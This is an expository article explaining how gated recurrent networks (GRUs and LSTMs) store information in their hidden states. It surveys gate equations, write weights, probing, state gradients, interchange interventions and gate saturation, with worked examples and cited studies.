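# How gated recurrent networks store and organise information in their hidden states

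## Gated recurrent networks and the question of where their memory lies

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time, such as the words of a sentence, the notes of a melody or the samples of a sound recording. After each item, the network computes a new vector of numbers, called the hidden state, and carries it to the next step. The vector's size is fixed however long the sequence is, so it has to hold everything the network will later need from earlier items. Gated recurrent networks are variants that control how much of each number in the old state is kept at each step. The two standard designs are the long short-term memory (LSTM, 1997) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU, 2014). It is not obvious from either design where in the vector a given item is stored, or in what form.

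The GRU originated in machine translation. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, trained one recurrent network to read an English phrase and a second to produce the French phrase. The second network received only the first network's final hidden state. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, study a simpler version of the same problem, in which a GRU reads up to nine random tokens, drawn from a set of 30 symbols, and must then output them in the same order. Because the tokens are random, none can be predicted from the others, so the final hidden state must store all of them.

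### Why plain recurrent networks lose old items

A plain recurrent network, without gates, computes its state as

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input vector at step $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous state, $W$ and $U$ are matrices of learned weights, $b$ is a learned vector of offsets (the bias), and tanh squashes each entry into the range from −1 to 1. The old state affects the new one only through $U$ and the tanh. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) point out in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* that a plain unit replaces its whole content at every step.

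A small change in the state $k$ steps ago therefore reaches the present multiplied by $k$ factors, one per step. For a single unit with a recurrent weight of 0.9, each factor is at most 0.9. *Gated Recurrent Networks*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, calculates that about 4% of the change remains after 30 steps and no more than 0.003% after 100. With many units, the factors are matrices. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) derives the conditions under which the product of these matrices shrinks exponentially because the recurrent weights are too small, or can grow very large because they are too large. The same product scales the error signal sent backwards through the steps during training, so a network that loses an item also gets almost no signal that it should have kept it.

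Plain networks can still have memory. In a borderline regime, where the largest eigenvalue of $U$ is close to 1 in size and the state is small enough for tanh to act almost linearly, some components of the state survive for many steps.

### The GRU equations

A gate is a vector whose entries all lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying another vector by it, entry by entry, lets some entries through and blocks others. The GRU has two gates:

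$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)$$
$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)$$
$$u_t = \tanh(W_h x_t + U_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b_h)$$
$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Each line has its own learned $W$, $U$ and $b$. The candidate $u_t$ is the new content proposed at step $t$, and the reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old state enters it. In the last line, the update gate $z_t$ mixes the old state and the candidate separately for each unit. A unit keeps its old value unchanged if its entry of $z_t$ is 0 and takes the candidate's value if the entry is 1.

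Sources use two conventions for $z_t$. Chung and colleagues and Csordás and colleagues use the form above. The original paper by Cho and colleagues, the Dive into Deep Learning chapter and the lecture notes by Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, multiply the old state by $z_t$, so 1 means keep. The text below uses 1 for overwrite and 0 for keep, with sources converted where necessary.

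With a constant update gate of 0.1, a stored value falls to half its size in roughly 7 steps. At 0.01 that takes 69 steps, and at 0.001 it takes 693 (converted from figures in Dive into Deep Learning). A gate close to 0 therefore creates what *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) describes as a path through the unrolled network along which the product of derivatives stays close to 1. The equations permit long memory but don't guarantee it. If all the biases start at zero, the gates start near 0.5 and a value halves at every step, so either training or a deliberate choice of starting bias has to move the gates closer to 0.

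Gating makes a large practical difference on some data. Chung and colleagues compared networks of plain, GRU and LSTM units with about the same number of parameters. On raw speech recordings cut into sequences of 8,000 samples, the test loss (average negative log-probability, lower is better) was 7.62 for the plain network, 0.88 for the GRU and 1.26 for the LSTM. On polyphonic music the three performed similarly, and the comparison did not establish which gated design is better.

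### The LSTM and its second vector

An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step: the hidden state $h_t$ and a cell state $c_t$. Three gates regulate the cell. The input gate $i_t$, the forget gate $f_t$ and the output gate $o_t$ all have the same form as $z_t$ above, each with its own weights. The rest is

$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$
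$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The input gate controls how much of the candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ enters the cell, the forget gate how much of the cell's old content remains, and the output gate how much of the cell's content passes into the hidden state. The forget gate's name is misleading because a value of 1 keeps the old content and a value of 0 erases it.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, built the first LSTM around a cell, a unit that feeds back into itself with a fixed weight of 1, so its value stays the same unless new input arrives. They added an input gate to protect that value from irrelevant inputs and an output gate to protect the rest of the network from the value, and reported that the network could learn to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps. Their version could add to a cell but had no gate for clearing it, so on continuous streams with no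 marked ends, a cell's value could grow until the network broke down. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins introduced the forget gate to fix this in *Learning to Forget* (2000).

A GRU is in effect an LSTM cell with no output gate and with $i_t = z_t$ and $f_t = 1 - z_t$, which ties writing to erasing. Because an LSTM has an output gate, its cell can store information that barely appears in the hidden state $h_t$. For example, if the cell's value is 0.8, with $f_t = 0.95$, $i_t = 0.1$, a candidate of −0.5 and $o_t = 0.2$, the cell moves to 0.71 but the hidden state is only 0.12. A GRU keeps everything in one vector, which is why Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs.

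### The write weight of a step

The GRU update refers to the previous state, which came from the same update one step earlier. Substituting once gives

$$h_2 = (1-z_2)\odot(1-z_1)\odot h_0 + (1-z_2)\odot z_1\odot u_1 + z_2\odot u_2$$

Carrying on to the final step $T$, from a starting state $h_0$ of zeros, gives

$$h_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \odot u_t, \qquad w_t = z_t \odot \prod_{s=t+1}^{T} (1 - z_s)$$

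The factor $w_t$ is the write weight of step $t$, which is the gate value at that step multiplied by the fraction kept by every later gate. Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, derived the matching formula for the LSTM cell, with $i_t$ in place of $z_t$ and the later forget gates in place of $1 - z_s$. In a GRU, the write weights and the weight left on $h_0$ add up to 1, so the state is a weighted average of everything written so far. An LSTM's weights can instead add up to as much as the length of the sequence.

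Here is one GRU unit over three steps, with gate values and candidates picked by hand:

| Step | $z_t$ | $u_t$ | $h_t$ | Write weight in $h_3$ | Contribution to $h_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.720 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405 | 0.324 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.598 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.050 | −0.025 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.200 |

The contributions add up to 0.499, the final value of the unit. The remaining 0.045 of weight belongs to the starting state, which was zero. The second step contributes little because its gate was nearly shut. The first step had a weight of 0.9 when the unit wrote it and ends with less than half of that, mostly because of the third gate. If the third gate had been 0.05, the first step would have ended with a weight of 0.77, and if it had been 1, the weight would have fallen to zero. We can't infer this history from 0.499 alone, since a unit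 that overwrote everything at step 3 with a candidate of 0.499 would end with the same value. To recover the separate items, we have to compare many units with different gate histories or know something about the sizes involved.

The formula has one term for each item, but the terms don't cleanly separate the items, because the candidate $u_t$ depends on $h_{t-1}$ and hence on all the earlier items. In the table, the content from step 3 could be partly, or even mainly, about item 1. The gates also depend on the earlier state. A write weight measures how much of the content written at a given step survives, but not what that content was about.

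Levy and colleagues have the most direct evidence of how much the dependence matters in practice. They trained LSTMs in which the candidate was a linear function of the current input alone, using settings that others had tuned for the full LSTM. On the Penn Treebank, a standard body of text for testing language models, perplexity (lower is better) was 80.5 for the simplified network, 83.9 for the full one and 140.9 for a network without gates. On English-to-German translation, the BLEU scores (higher is better) were 37.84, 38.19 and 26.52 respectively. So the weighted sum can account for most of an LSTM's performance on language tasks. But the simplified networks were trained without the dependence from the start, and an ordinary LSTM may still use it. Their gates also still took the hidden state as input, so earlier items could still affect the weights.

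### Directions, subspaces and variance

Each write weight belongs to a single unit, but information in a hidden state may be spread over several units, so it is usually described geometrically. A hidden state $h$ with $N$ units is a point in an $N$-dimensional space. A direction is a vector $v$ of length 1, and the state's position along it is $v \cdot h$, a weighted sum of the units. A direction can represent a single unit or the difference between two units, scaled to length 1. A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of a few chosen directions, such as a plane through the origin in three dimensions.

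Suppose a network with two units reads two tokens, each either A or B, and ends in one of four states:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| AB | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| BB | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| BA | −0.6 | −0.8 |

Along the diagonal $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the four states lie at 0.99, 0.99, −0.99 and −0.99, and the sign gives the first token. Along the other diagonal, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, they lie at 0.14, −0.14, −0.14 and 0.14, and the sign gives the second token. No single threshold on either unit alone separates the two values of the second token.

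Variance along a direction is the average squared distance of the states from their mean, measured along that direction. In this example it is 0.98 on the first diagonal and 0.02 on the second. These diagonals are the principal components of the four states. The first principal component is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. (They are the eigenvectors of the states' covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the variance along a unit vector $v$ is $v^\top \Sigma v$.) Keeping only the first component would retain 98% of the variance but lose the second token completely. Variance measures how far the state moves across a given set of inputs, which need not match how much that movement affects the output.

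### The linear representation hypothesis and the candidate answers

In the two-unit example, each token has its own direction. The linear representation hypothesis is that neural networks generally encode concepts this way. Csordás and colleagues adopt Lewis Smith's distinction between a weak form of the hypothesis, in which networks encode some concepts as directions, and a strong form, in which they encode all concepts that way. An older wording added that each feature takes up just one dimension, but later work found features that need several, and the debate has moved to the claim about directions.

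If the strong form is true, a thorough search through the directions and subspaces of a hidden state finds all the information there. If only the weak form is true, a search that finds nothing may have missed information stored in some other format. One good counterexample would refute the strong form but not the weak one. Csordás and colleagues argue that their smallest GRUs, with 48 and 64 units, are such a counterexample.

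Research on where a gated network keeps its information has produced five main answers:

- A unit whose update gate stays close to 0 holds its value until the gate opens and new content overwrites it (gate saturation).
- Each position in the sequence has its own subspace, which holds the item from that position and nothing else.
- Items from all positions share the same directions, and the size of each item's contribution marks its position (a magnitude code).
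- Information that the task depends on lies along directions in which the hidden state varies little.
- For running totals and similar summaries, the state settles into attractors, which are states that repeated updates converge on, and each attractor stands for one value of the summary.

Several of these accounts can be true of the same network because they don't all describe the same thing. Saturation concerns the gates, subspaces, magnitudes and low variance concern the geometry, and the attractor account concerns the quantity that the network stores. Gate behaviour can also produce the geometry. Suppose a network has two units and receives two items. If the first unit stops updating after item 1 and the second unit overwrites its contents with item 2, the write weights for items 1 and 2 are 1 and 0 in the first unit and 0 and 1 in the second, so each item has its own direction. If both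 units write item 1 fully and then write item 2 with a gate value of 0.3, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3 in both units, and only their magnitudes distinguish the items.

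## Methods for locating information in a hidden state

The five accounts make different predictions about where an item sits in the hidden state. Researchers can't test these predictions by inspecting the state's values alone, so they fit a second model to the states, differentiate the state with respect to earlier inputs, or edit the state and observe how the output changes. These procedures support different conclusions, so a result from one can't replace a result from another.

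### Probes and diagnostic classifiers

A probe is a separate model that predicts some fact about the input from the hidden state. To build one, a researcher runs the trained network on many sequences with its weights frozen, records $h_t$ at each step and labels each state with that fact. The researcher then fits a simple model to predict the label from the state and measures its accuracy on new sequences. The model is usually linear, $\hat{y} = v \cdot h_t + c$, because a linear model can do little computation of its own. If it predicts accurately, the label can be read from the state along the direction $v$.

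In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) used probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to test whole strategies as well as single facts. Their networks read arithmetic expressions such as (10 − (5 + 3)) one symbol at a time and had to give the answer at the end. The numerals ranged from −10 to 10, the only operators were plus and minus, and each operation had its own pair of brackets, so an expression with nine numerals had 33 symbols. They trained 20 GRUs with 15 units each on expressions of one, two, four, five and seven numerals, using 3,000 of each length. Most of these networks also handled lengths absent from training, up to nine numerals, with errors that grew slowly as the expressions got longer.

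Hupkes and colleagues considered two ways of solving the task. Under the recursive strategy, the network works out the value inside the current brackets. Whenever a new bracket opens, it sets aside the result so far and the pending operator, and picks them up again when the bracket closes. Under the cumulative strategy, it keeps one running total for the whole expression and adds or subtracts each numeral on arrival. This needs no store of partial results, but the network has to know its current mode (whether to add or subtract the next numeral) and remember earlier modes so that it can return to them when a bracket closes. For the expression (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), the strategies call for these values:

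| Just read | Recursive: value inside current brackets | Cumulative: running total | Cumulative: mode applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | add |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | subtract |
| 3 | −1 | 6 | add |
| 7 | 6 | −1 | subtract |
| final bracket | −1 | −1 | |

On 5,000 expressions with nine numerals, linear probes fitted to the hidden states of the best GRU predicted the running totals with a correlation of 0.95, but the recursive values with a correlation of only 0.52. A probe for the mode was right 98–100% of the time on expressions of up to five numerals and 93% at nine. The running totals and recursive values agree at the start and end of every expression, so a network that tracked only the running total could still produce some correlation with the recursive values.

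These results are evidence against the network keeping a stack of partial results, but the cumulative strategy doesn't fit as well as the averages suggest. In a left-branching expression, such as (((a − b) − c) − d), brackets close before the next numeral, so the strategy depends on stored modes. In a right-branching one, such as (a − (b − (c − d))), all the brackets close at the end, so the stored modes are never needed. If the network used this strategy, the probes should do at least as well on right-branching expressions. Instead, they did very well on left-branching expressions and poorly on right-branching ones, where the GRU also performed much worse. The predicted totals also changed slightly at every symbol, whereas the true running total stays constant and then jumps. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network roughly approximates the cumulative strategy, but did not explain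 the mismatch.

In *Understanding Memory Modules on Learning Simple Algorithms*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2019) objected that the intermediate results in this kind of task take too many values, with too few examples of each, to verify a strategy. Their version keeps only the last digit of each intermediate result, which leaves ten possible values and plenty of examples of each. They applied it to networks with an external memory and, for comparison, to a plain recurrent network and an LSTM, but not to a GRU.

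Hupkes and colleagues also counted how often each gate of a GRU was below 0.1 or above 0.9, and plotted the results. Most update gates saturated at one end only. Some units held their values for much of the time, with an update gate near 0, and a few did so more often as the arithmetic expressions got longer. Several reset gates also spent much of their time near 0, which keeps the old state out of the candidate state. The researchers found such statistics hard to interpret, and how the gates contribute to the arithmetic remained an open question.

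### What a probe's success or failure can mean

A probe can read a value that the network never uses. Suppose a network with two units reads two tokens, each either A or B, and has to report only the first. Unit 1 ends at 0.9 if the first token was A and at −0.9 if it was B. Unit 2 records the second token in the same way, because its update gate was open at the last step. The output layer computes $5h_1 + 0h_2$. A probe with $v = (0, 1)$ recovers the second token every time, yet we could set unit 2 to any value without changing the output.

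The arithmetic GRU may have a unit that holds information the network doesn't use. Two of its 15 units changed sharply whenever the mode changed, but the output layer gave one of them hardly any weight. That unit may still affect the answer through the recurrent weights, and we can't determine whether it does with a probe.

A probe's failure is at least as ambiguous as its success. If unit 2's gate had stayed shut when the second token arrived, a probe for that token would fail because the state contained no trace of it. With both tokens stored, a linear probe for whether they match would also fail, even though the state contains the answer. The product $h_1 h_2$ is positive for a match and negative otherwise, but a weighted sum of the two units with a single threshold can classify at most three of the four states correctly.

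Fitting the probe can also go wrong. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tried several settings for the penalty on large weights in a linear probe. One overly strict setting cut the probe's accuracy at one layer from 0.978 to 0.418. The hidden states were the same throughout, so someone who had tried only that setting might have reported that most of the information was missing.

A more flexible probe helps only if it suits the way the network encodes information. Csordás and colleagues trained linear probes, and probes with an extra hidden layer, to read the whole sequence at once from the final state of their 64-unit GRUs. Both kinds failed, although the GRUs could repeat the sequences and so must have stored them. Probes succeeded when they produced one token at a time and received each token back as input. When a network can output an item from its state alone, a probe's failure to find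 that item is due to the item's format or the quality of the fit, not the item's absence.

A flexible enough probe may learn to compute the answer instead of reading it from the hidden state. A common safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on meaningless labels. Jiang shuffled whole series of labels between sequences. Probes trained on these labels for a two-valued quantity scored between 0.498 and 0.502, where guessing gives 0.5, while probes trained on the correct labels scored nearly 1. This shows that the probes can't fit just any labels, but it doesn't show that the network uses the information found by the probes trained on the correct ones.

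### Gradients of the state with respect to earlier inputs

Probes require the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. State-gradient analysis starts from the inputs and asks how much a small change in an earlier one would move the present state. Verwimp, Van hamme and Wambacq, in *State Gradients for Analyzing Memory in LSTM Language Models*, represent each word by a vector $e$, called its embedding, and compute the matrix

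$$G_{t,\tau} = \frac{\partial s_t}{\partial e_{t-\tau}}$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ (for an LSTM, usually the cell state) and $\tau$ is the delay in words. Unlike a write weight, the gradient also covers indirect effects, such as an early word that changes a later gate.

They average the matrices over all steps for each delay, which gives $\bar{G}_\tau$, and then apply singular value decomposition:

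$$\bar{G}_\tau = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each term pairs a direction $v_i$ in embedding space with a direction $u_i$ in the state. A step of length 1 along $v_i$ moves the state by $\sigma_i$ along $u_i$. The largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, therefore measures how strongly the state responds to the best-remembered property of a word $\tau$ steps ago. The ratio of $\sigma_1$ to the sum of all the singular values measures how selective the memory is; it is near 1 when only one direction matters.

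The raw singular values depend on how the embeddings are scaled. If singular and plural nouns lie 2 units apart along a direction with a gradient of 0.1, and present and past verbs lie 0.2 units apart along another direction with a gradient of 1, both differences move the state by 0.2. Yet the raw singular values would make tense look ten times better remembered than number. Verwimp and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the gradient matrix by a matrix $D$, chosen so that $DD^\top$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. The singular values then measure the effect of a step of typical size in each direction.

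To check the method, they trained an LSTM with 50 units on a synthetic stream in which they knew what had to be remembered. Each 16-token cycle began with a new random token, followed by 15 copies of the token that had opened the previous cycle. The network learned this task almost perfectly. A new token's influence on the cell state first fell, then rose as the time to reproduce it approached. The influence dropped stepwise at multiples of 16 tokens and was very small after 32 tokens, once the last copy had passed. The accuracy of linear classifiers trained to recover the token from the state also fell to just above chance at that point.

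The same network stored the repetition count and the token identity in different directions of its cell state. A classifier restricted to five of these directions recovered the count with 86% accuracy but the token with only 11%, close to chance for ten tokens. With the remaining 45 directions, accuracy was 17% for the count and 93% for the token.

Verwimp and colleagues tracked the influence of words over delays of up to about 50 words in English text from the Penn Treebank. In a trained LSTM with 256 units, this influence fell quickly at first and then more slowly, whereas in an LSTM with random weights it decayed exponentially. After more than 40 words, about five directions accounted for nearly all the remaining influence. Common grammatical words faded faster than rarer words with more meaning. Based on the fitted decay rates, the influence of "the" halves roughly every word and that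 of "congressional" roughly every six words.

The largest singular value for a GRU of the same size lay between those for the LSTM's cell state and hidden state. The GRU's memory also narrowed to a few directions more slowly than the LSTM's. Verwimp and colleagues suggest that the LSTM can be more selective because it doesn't have to erase old information to write new information. In a plain network, the influence was below $10^{-10}$ after 20 words, but this comparison is less informative than it seems because the plain network had hardly learned the task. Its test perplexity was 648, against 104 for the LSTM and 108 for the GRU.

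The method can also test a property chosen in advance. The researcher takes the difference $d$ between the average embeddings of two classes of words, scales it in the same way as the embeddings, and divides the length of $\bar{G}_\tau d$ by $\sigma_1$. This ratio is 1 if the state responds to this difference as strongly as to any other. For the difference between possessive and other nouns ("japan's" against "japan"), the ratio was almost 0.8 on the word itself and was at first higher than for the difference between singular and plural.

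A gradient describes only small changes, however, and a stored item can have a gradient of almost zero. Let a unit compute $h = \tanh(10x)$ for an input $x$ that is always 1 or −1. The state is then almost exactly 1 or −1 and records the input perfectly, but its derivative with respect to $x$ is about $8 \times 10^{-8}$, because the tanh is flat at those points. A saturated gate can hide an item in the same way. Averaging can hide one too, if a word pushes the state in opposite directions in different contexts and the gradients cancel. A large singular value is therefore good evidence that an earlier input still affects the state, while a small one is weak evidence that the network has forgotten it. (Fixed-point analysis, which also relies on derivatives, looks for states that the update leaves unchanged and is mainly useful for running totals.)

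### Interchange interventions and distributed alignment search

Probes and gradients don't change the network's behaviour, but an interchange intervention can. It replaces part of the hidden state from one input (the base) with the same part of the state from another input (the source). If that part holds a particular item, the network should behave as though only that item had changed in the base.

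Csordás and colleagues build their test cases backwards from the answer. To get a four-token case, they would start with a random target such as D F A C and choose some positions to swap, here 1 and 3. Random tokens replace the target at those positions in the base and at all the other positions in the source:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | H | F | B | C |
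| Source | D | E | A | G |
| Expected output after the swap | D | F | A | C |

Neither input contains the whole target, D F A C. The network outputs it only if the swap carries over items 1 and 3 from the source and leaves the other two unchanged. If the swap moves too little, the old first token may remain, giving H F A C. If it moves too much, it may also bring over the source's last token, giving D F A G.

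The difficulty is to know which part of the state to swap, since an item may be spread over many units. Distributed alignment search learns this from examples. In the version that Csordás and colleagues use, the GRU's own weights stay frozen and the search goes as follows:

1. Run the GRU on the base and the source, and record the final states $h^b$ and $h^s$.
2. Multiply both by a learned rotation matrix, giving $\bar{h}^b = Rh^b$ and $\bar{h}^s = Rh^s$. Each entry of a rotated state is the position of the original state along one learned direction.
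3. Assign every rotated dimension to at most one position in the sequence, by means of a learned matrix $A$ of zeros and ones. Some dimensions can remain unassigned, for example because they store the length of the sequence.
4. Form a vector $m$ with a 1 for each dimension assigned to a position that is due to be swapped, and a 0 elsewhere. Then combine the two states: $\bar{h}' = m \odot \bar{h}^s + (1 - m) \odot \bar{h}^b$.
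5. Rotate back to the original units with $h' = R^\top \bar{h}'$.
6. Let the GRU generate its output from $h'$, compare this with the expected output, and adjust $R$ and $A$ to reduce the error.

The search can't compute gradients through a choice between 0 and 1. It therefore learns a score for each pairing of a dimension with a position, makes a hard random choice based on the scores, and uses a smooth approximation of that choice to calculate the gradients. It also learns how many dimensions to assign to each position, because few sequences are long enough to have a ninth token, for example, and a network might reserve more room for the early positions.

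The two-unit table from the previous section shows why the rotation is necessary. The state was (0.8, 0.6) for AA and (−0.8, −0.6) for BB. Suppose AA is the base, BB is the source, and we want to replace only the first token. Copying unit 1 from the source without rotating gives (−0.8, 0.6), which is not the state for any input. Rotating onto the two diagonals turns the base into (0.99, 0.14) and the source into (−0.99, −0.14). Taking the first entry from the source and the second from the base gives (−0.99, 0.14), which rotates back to (−0.6, −0.8), the state the network reaches after reading BA.

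When the swaps work on sequences outside the training data, we learn that the chosen subspaces carry the items and that changing them controls the output, which no probe can establish. A failure is harder to interpret because the network may use a non-linear code, or the search may have missed the right rotation. Csordás and colleagues found separate subspaces for each position in their largest GRUs but not in their smallest. To check whether the search was at fault, they ran it on equally small networks that don't receive their own output as input, and it succeeded.

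If replacing a subspace changes the output as predicted, the subspace can control the output, but the network may not use it that way in ordinary operation. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which such a replacement worked through a parallel pathway that was normally dormant.

### Deleting a direction and refitting the probe

A simpler intervention uses the probe itself. The researcher takes the probe's direction $v$, scaled to length 1, and removes it from the state:

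$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

Removing a direction $v$ from the hidden state sets the state's position along $v$ to zero and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged. Researchers commonly treat a large drop in task accuracy as a sign that the network needs the information along $v$, and little or no drop as a sign that it doesn't.

Jiang objects that deleting the direction a probe reads doesn't remove the information. Suppose a state has two units that both hold the value $y$, so $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first unit. Deleting its direction leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe no longer works, but a new one can recover $y$ exactly from the second unit. If the rest of the network reads the first unit, performance collapses, and if it reads the second, performance doesn't change. Neither result shows what the network would do without $y$.

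The remedy is to fit a new probe to the edited states before drawing any conclusion. Jiang did this for five kinds of network, including LSTMs and GRUs, on three tasks, with four training runs for each combination. The tasks were to track whether a string of zeros and ones has so far contained an odd or even number of ones (parity), the order of three objects as they are rearranged, and how deeply brackets are nested. After Jiang deleted one direction, the refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 runs. The two exceptions were Mamba networks, a newer recurrent design, so the result held in all 24 LSTM and GRU runs.

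Jiang used iterative nullspace projection to remove more information. This method fits a linear probe, deletes its direction, fits a new probe to what remains, and repeats until no linear probe does better than guessing. Deleting all the collected directions in the running network then tests whether it still works without information that a linear probe could read. Deleting many directions does damage regardless of what they contain, so Jiang compared the result with deleting the same number of random directions. The layers were 128 units wide, and the procedure stopped after at most 100 directions.

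For the gated networks the averages were as follows. Task loss is the share of above-chance accuracy that the network loses, with the loss from random directions in brackets:

| Task | Network | Guessing | Fresh probe after 100 deletions | Task loss, 32 directions | Task loss, 100 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | LSTM | 0.50 | 0.86 | 45% (0%) | 97% (0%) |
| Parity | GRU | 0.50 | 0.65 | 60% (0%) | 78% (2%) |
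| Order of three objects | LSTM | 0.17 | 0.56 | 29% (0%) | 93% (0%) |
| Order of three objects | GRU | 0.17 | 0.35 | 25% (0%) | 85% (3%) |
| Bracket depth | LSTM | 0.09 | 0.42 | 57% (28%) | 86% (63%) |
| Bracket depth | GRU | 0.09 | 0.38 | 73% (14%) | 90% (64%) |

On the first two tasks, the chosen directions clearly matter, because deleting random ones barely reduces performance. The evidence for bracket depth is weaker, since deleting even 100 random directions cuts the network's performance by nearly two-thirds. Jiang concludes that the information a probe can read in these networks is essential to the task, even where deleting a single direction had seemed harmless.

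For LSTMs and GRUs, the test doesn't fully support that conclusion. All six combinations reached the limit of 100 deleted directions before the probe's accuracy fell to chance. In the parity LSTM, a fresh probe was still 86% accurate when the network had lost 97% of its own accuracy. Jiang argues, for single directions, that a loss of performance can't show that the network needs some information while that information is still readable, and the same reasoning applies here. The results do show that the later layers depend on the deleted directions. Even complete erasure would remove only what linear probes can read, as Jiang acknowledges, so a value could survive in a non-linear form.

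The size of the contrast with deleting a single direction is also uncertain. Jiang's main text reports that deleting one direction causes a loss of 0–4.9% on the first two tasks for every kind of network, but an appendix reports losses on parity of 19% for Mamba and 32% for a transformer (a network without recurrence). The refitting argument doesn't depend on which figures are right, because it concerns what remains in the edited state.

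Jiang's networks stack four recurrent layers, and the edits change the vector that each layer passes up to the next but not the hidden state that it carries forward in time. Editing $h_t$ would also change the gates and candidates at every later step, so the network could amplify the damage or restore the missing value from other units.

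## How saturated gates hold and overwrite values

A GRU unit acts as a latch when its update gate stays close to 0. It holds one value until the gate opens and the candidate overwrites it.

Suppose a unit records whether a text is inside quotation marks, with 1 for inside and −1 for outside. Let the input to its update gate be 7 at a quotation mark and −7 at any other character, so the gate values are 0.999 and 0.0009. Let the candidate be $\tanh(-5h_{t-1})$, which is close to 1 or −1 and has the opposite sign to the current value. An opening mark then flips the unit from −1 to 1. Over the next 230 ordinary characters, the unit drifts down to 0.62 because each character lets in a little of the candidate. The closing mark flips it to −0.99, which removes the drift. If the gate were at 0.1 for ordinary characters, the unit would fall from 1 to 0.10 within six characters.

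### How long a gate can hold a value

A unit that keeps a constant fraction $f$ of its old value at each step and receives no new content retains a fraction $f^k$ of the original value after $k$ steps. In a GRU, $f$ is $1 - z$; in an LSTM cell, it is the forget gate's value. The half-life is $\ln 2 / (-\ln f)$ steps.

| Kept per step, $f$ | GRU update gate, $z$ | Half-life in steps | Left after 100 steps | Input to the update gate |
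|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | practically nothing | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 6.6 | 0.003% | −2.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 69 | 37% | −4.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 693 | 90% | −6.9 |

The last three rows all reach the usual threshold for saturation, yet their half-lives differ by a factor of about 100. Counting saturated gates therefore doesn't show whether a unit holds a value for the length of a word or of a chapter. The matching threshold at the other end is more informative, because an update gate of 0.9 removes 90% of the old value in one step and leaves only 1% after two. A unit can overwrite a value with just one or two steps of saturation, but holding a value requires saturation at every step, and the small losses compound.

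### Gates and cells in character-level networks

*Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015) was an early study of gate saturation on real text. It trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs with one to three layers to predict the next character in *War and Peace* (3.3 million characters) and in the Linux kernel source code (6.2 million). It counted a gate as left-saturated when its value was below 0.1 and right-saturated when it was above 0.9. Each gate was then plotted as a point whose coordinates were the fractions of time it spent left-saturated and right-saturated on test text. Gates that rarely saturate lie near the origin, and gates that are nearly always saturated on one side lie far along one axis.

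Many of the LSTM's forget gates were often above 0.9. Several were above it almost all the time, and Karpathy and colleagues described their cells as nearly perfect integrators, since they keep their old content and add to it. No forget gate was consistently below 0.1, so no cell was purely feed-forward, without memory. No output gate was consistently open or shut.

In "Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks", gates in the higher layers were usually close to 0 or 1, but first-layer gates mostly had intermediate values. This happened in all the models tested, and the paper could not explain it. In the GRU, first-layer update gates were rarely below 0.1 and reset gates almost never above 0.9, which the paper took as a sign that this layer hardly uses its previous state. The counts support a weaker conclusion. An update gate that stays between 0.1 and 0.9 cannot store a value for long,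 but a gate at 0.3 still keeps 70% of the old value at each step, enough to carry information across a short word.

The researchers also coloured the text by the value of individual LSTM cells and looked for patterns. One cell was active inside quotation marks. Others responded to comments and strings in the code, to the condition after an "if", or to the depth of indentation. Another started each line high and fell slightly with each character until the line ended, so it worked as a counter instead of holding a fixed value. Karpathy estimated that about 5% of cells had an interpretable role.

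The quotation cell tracked a passage of about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back through only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells form on shorter passages and then generalise to longer ones. The latch mechanism makes this plausible, because a gate that stays nearly shut on ordinary characters does so no matter how many the network has read.

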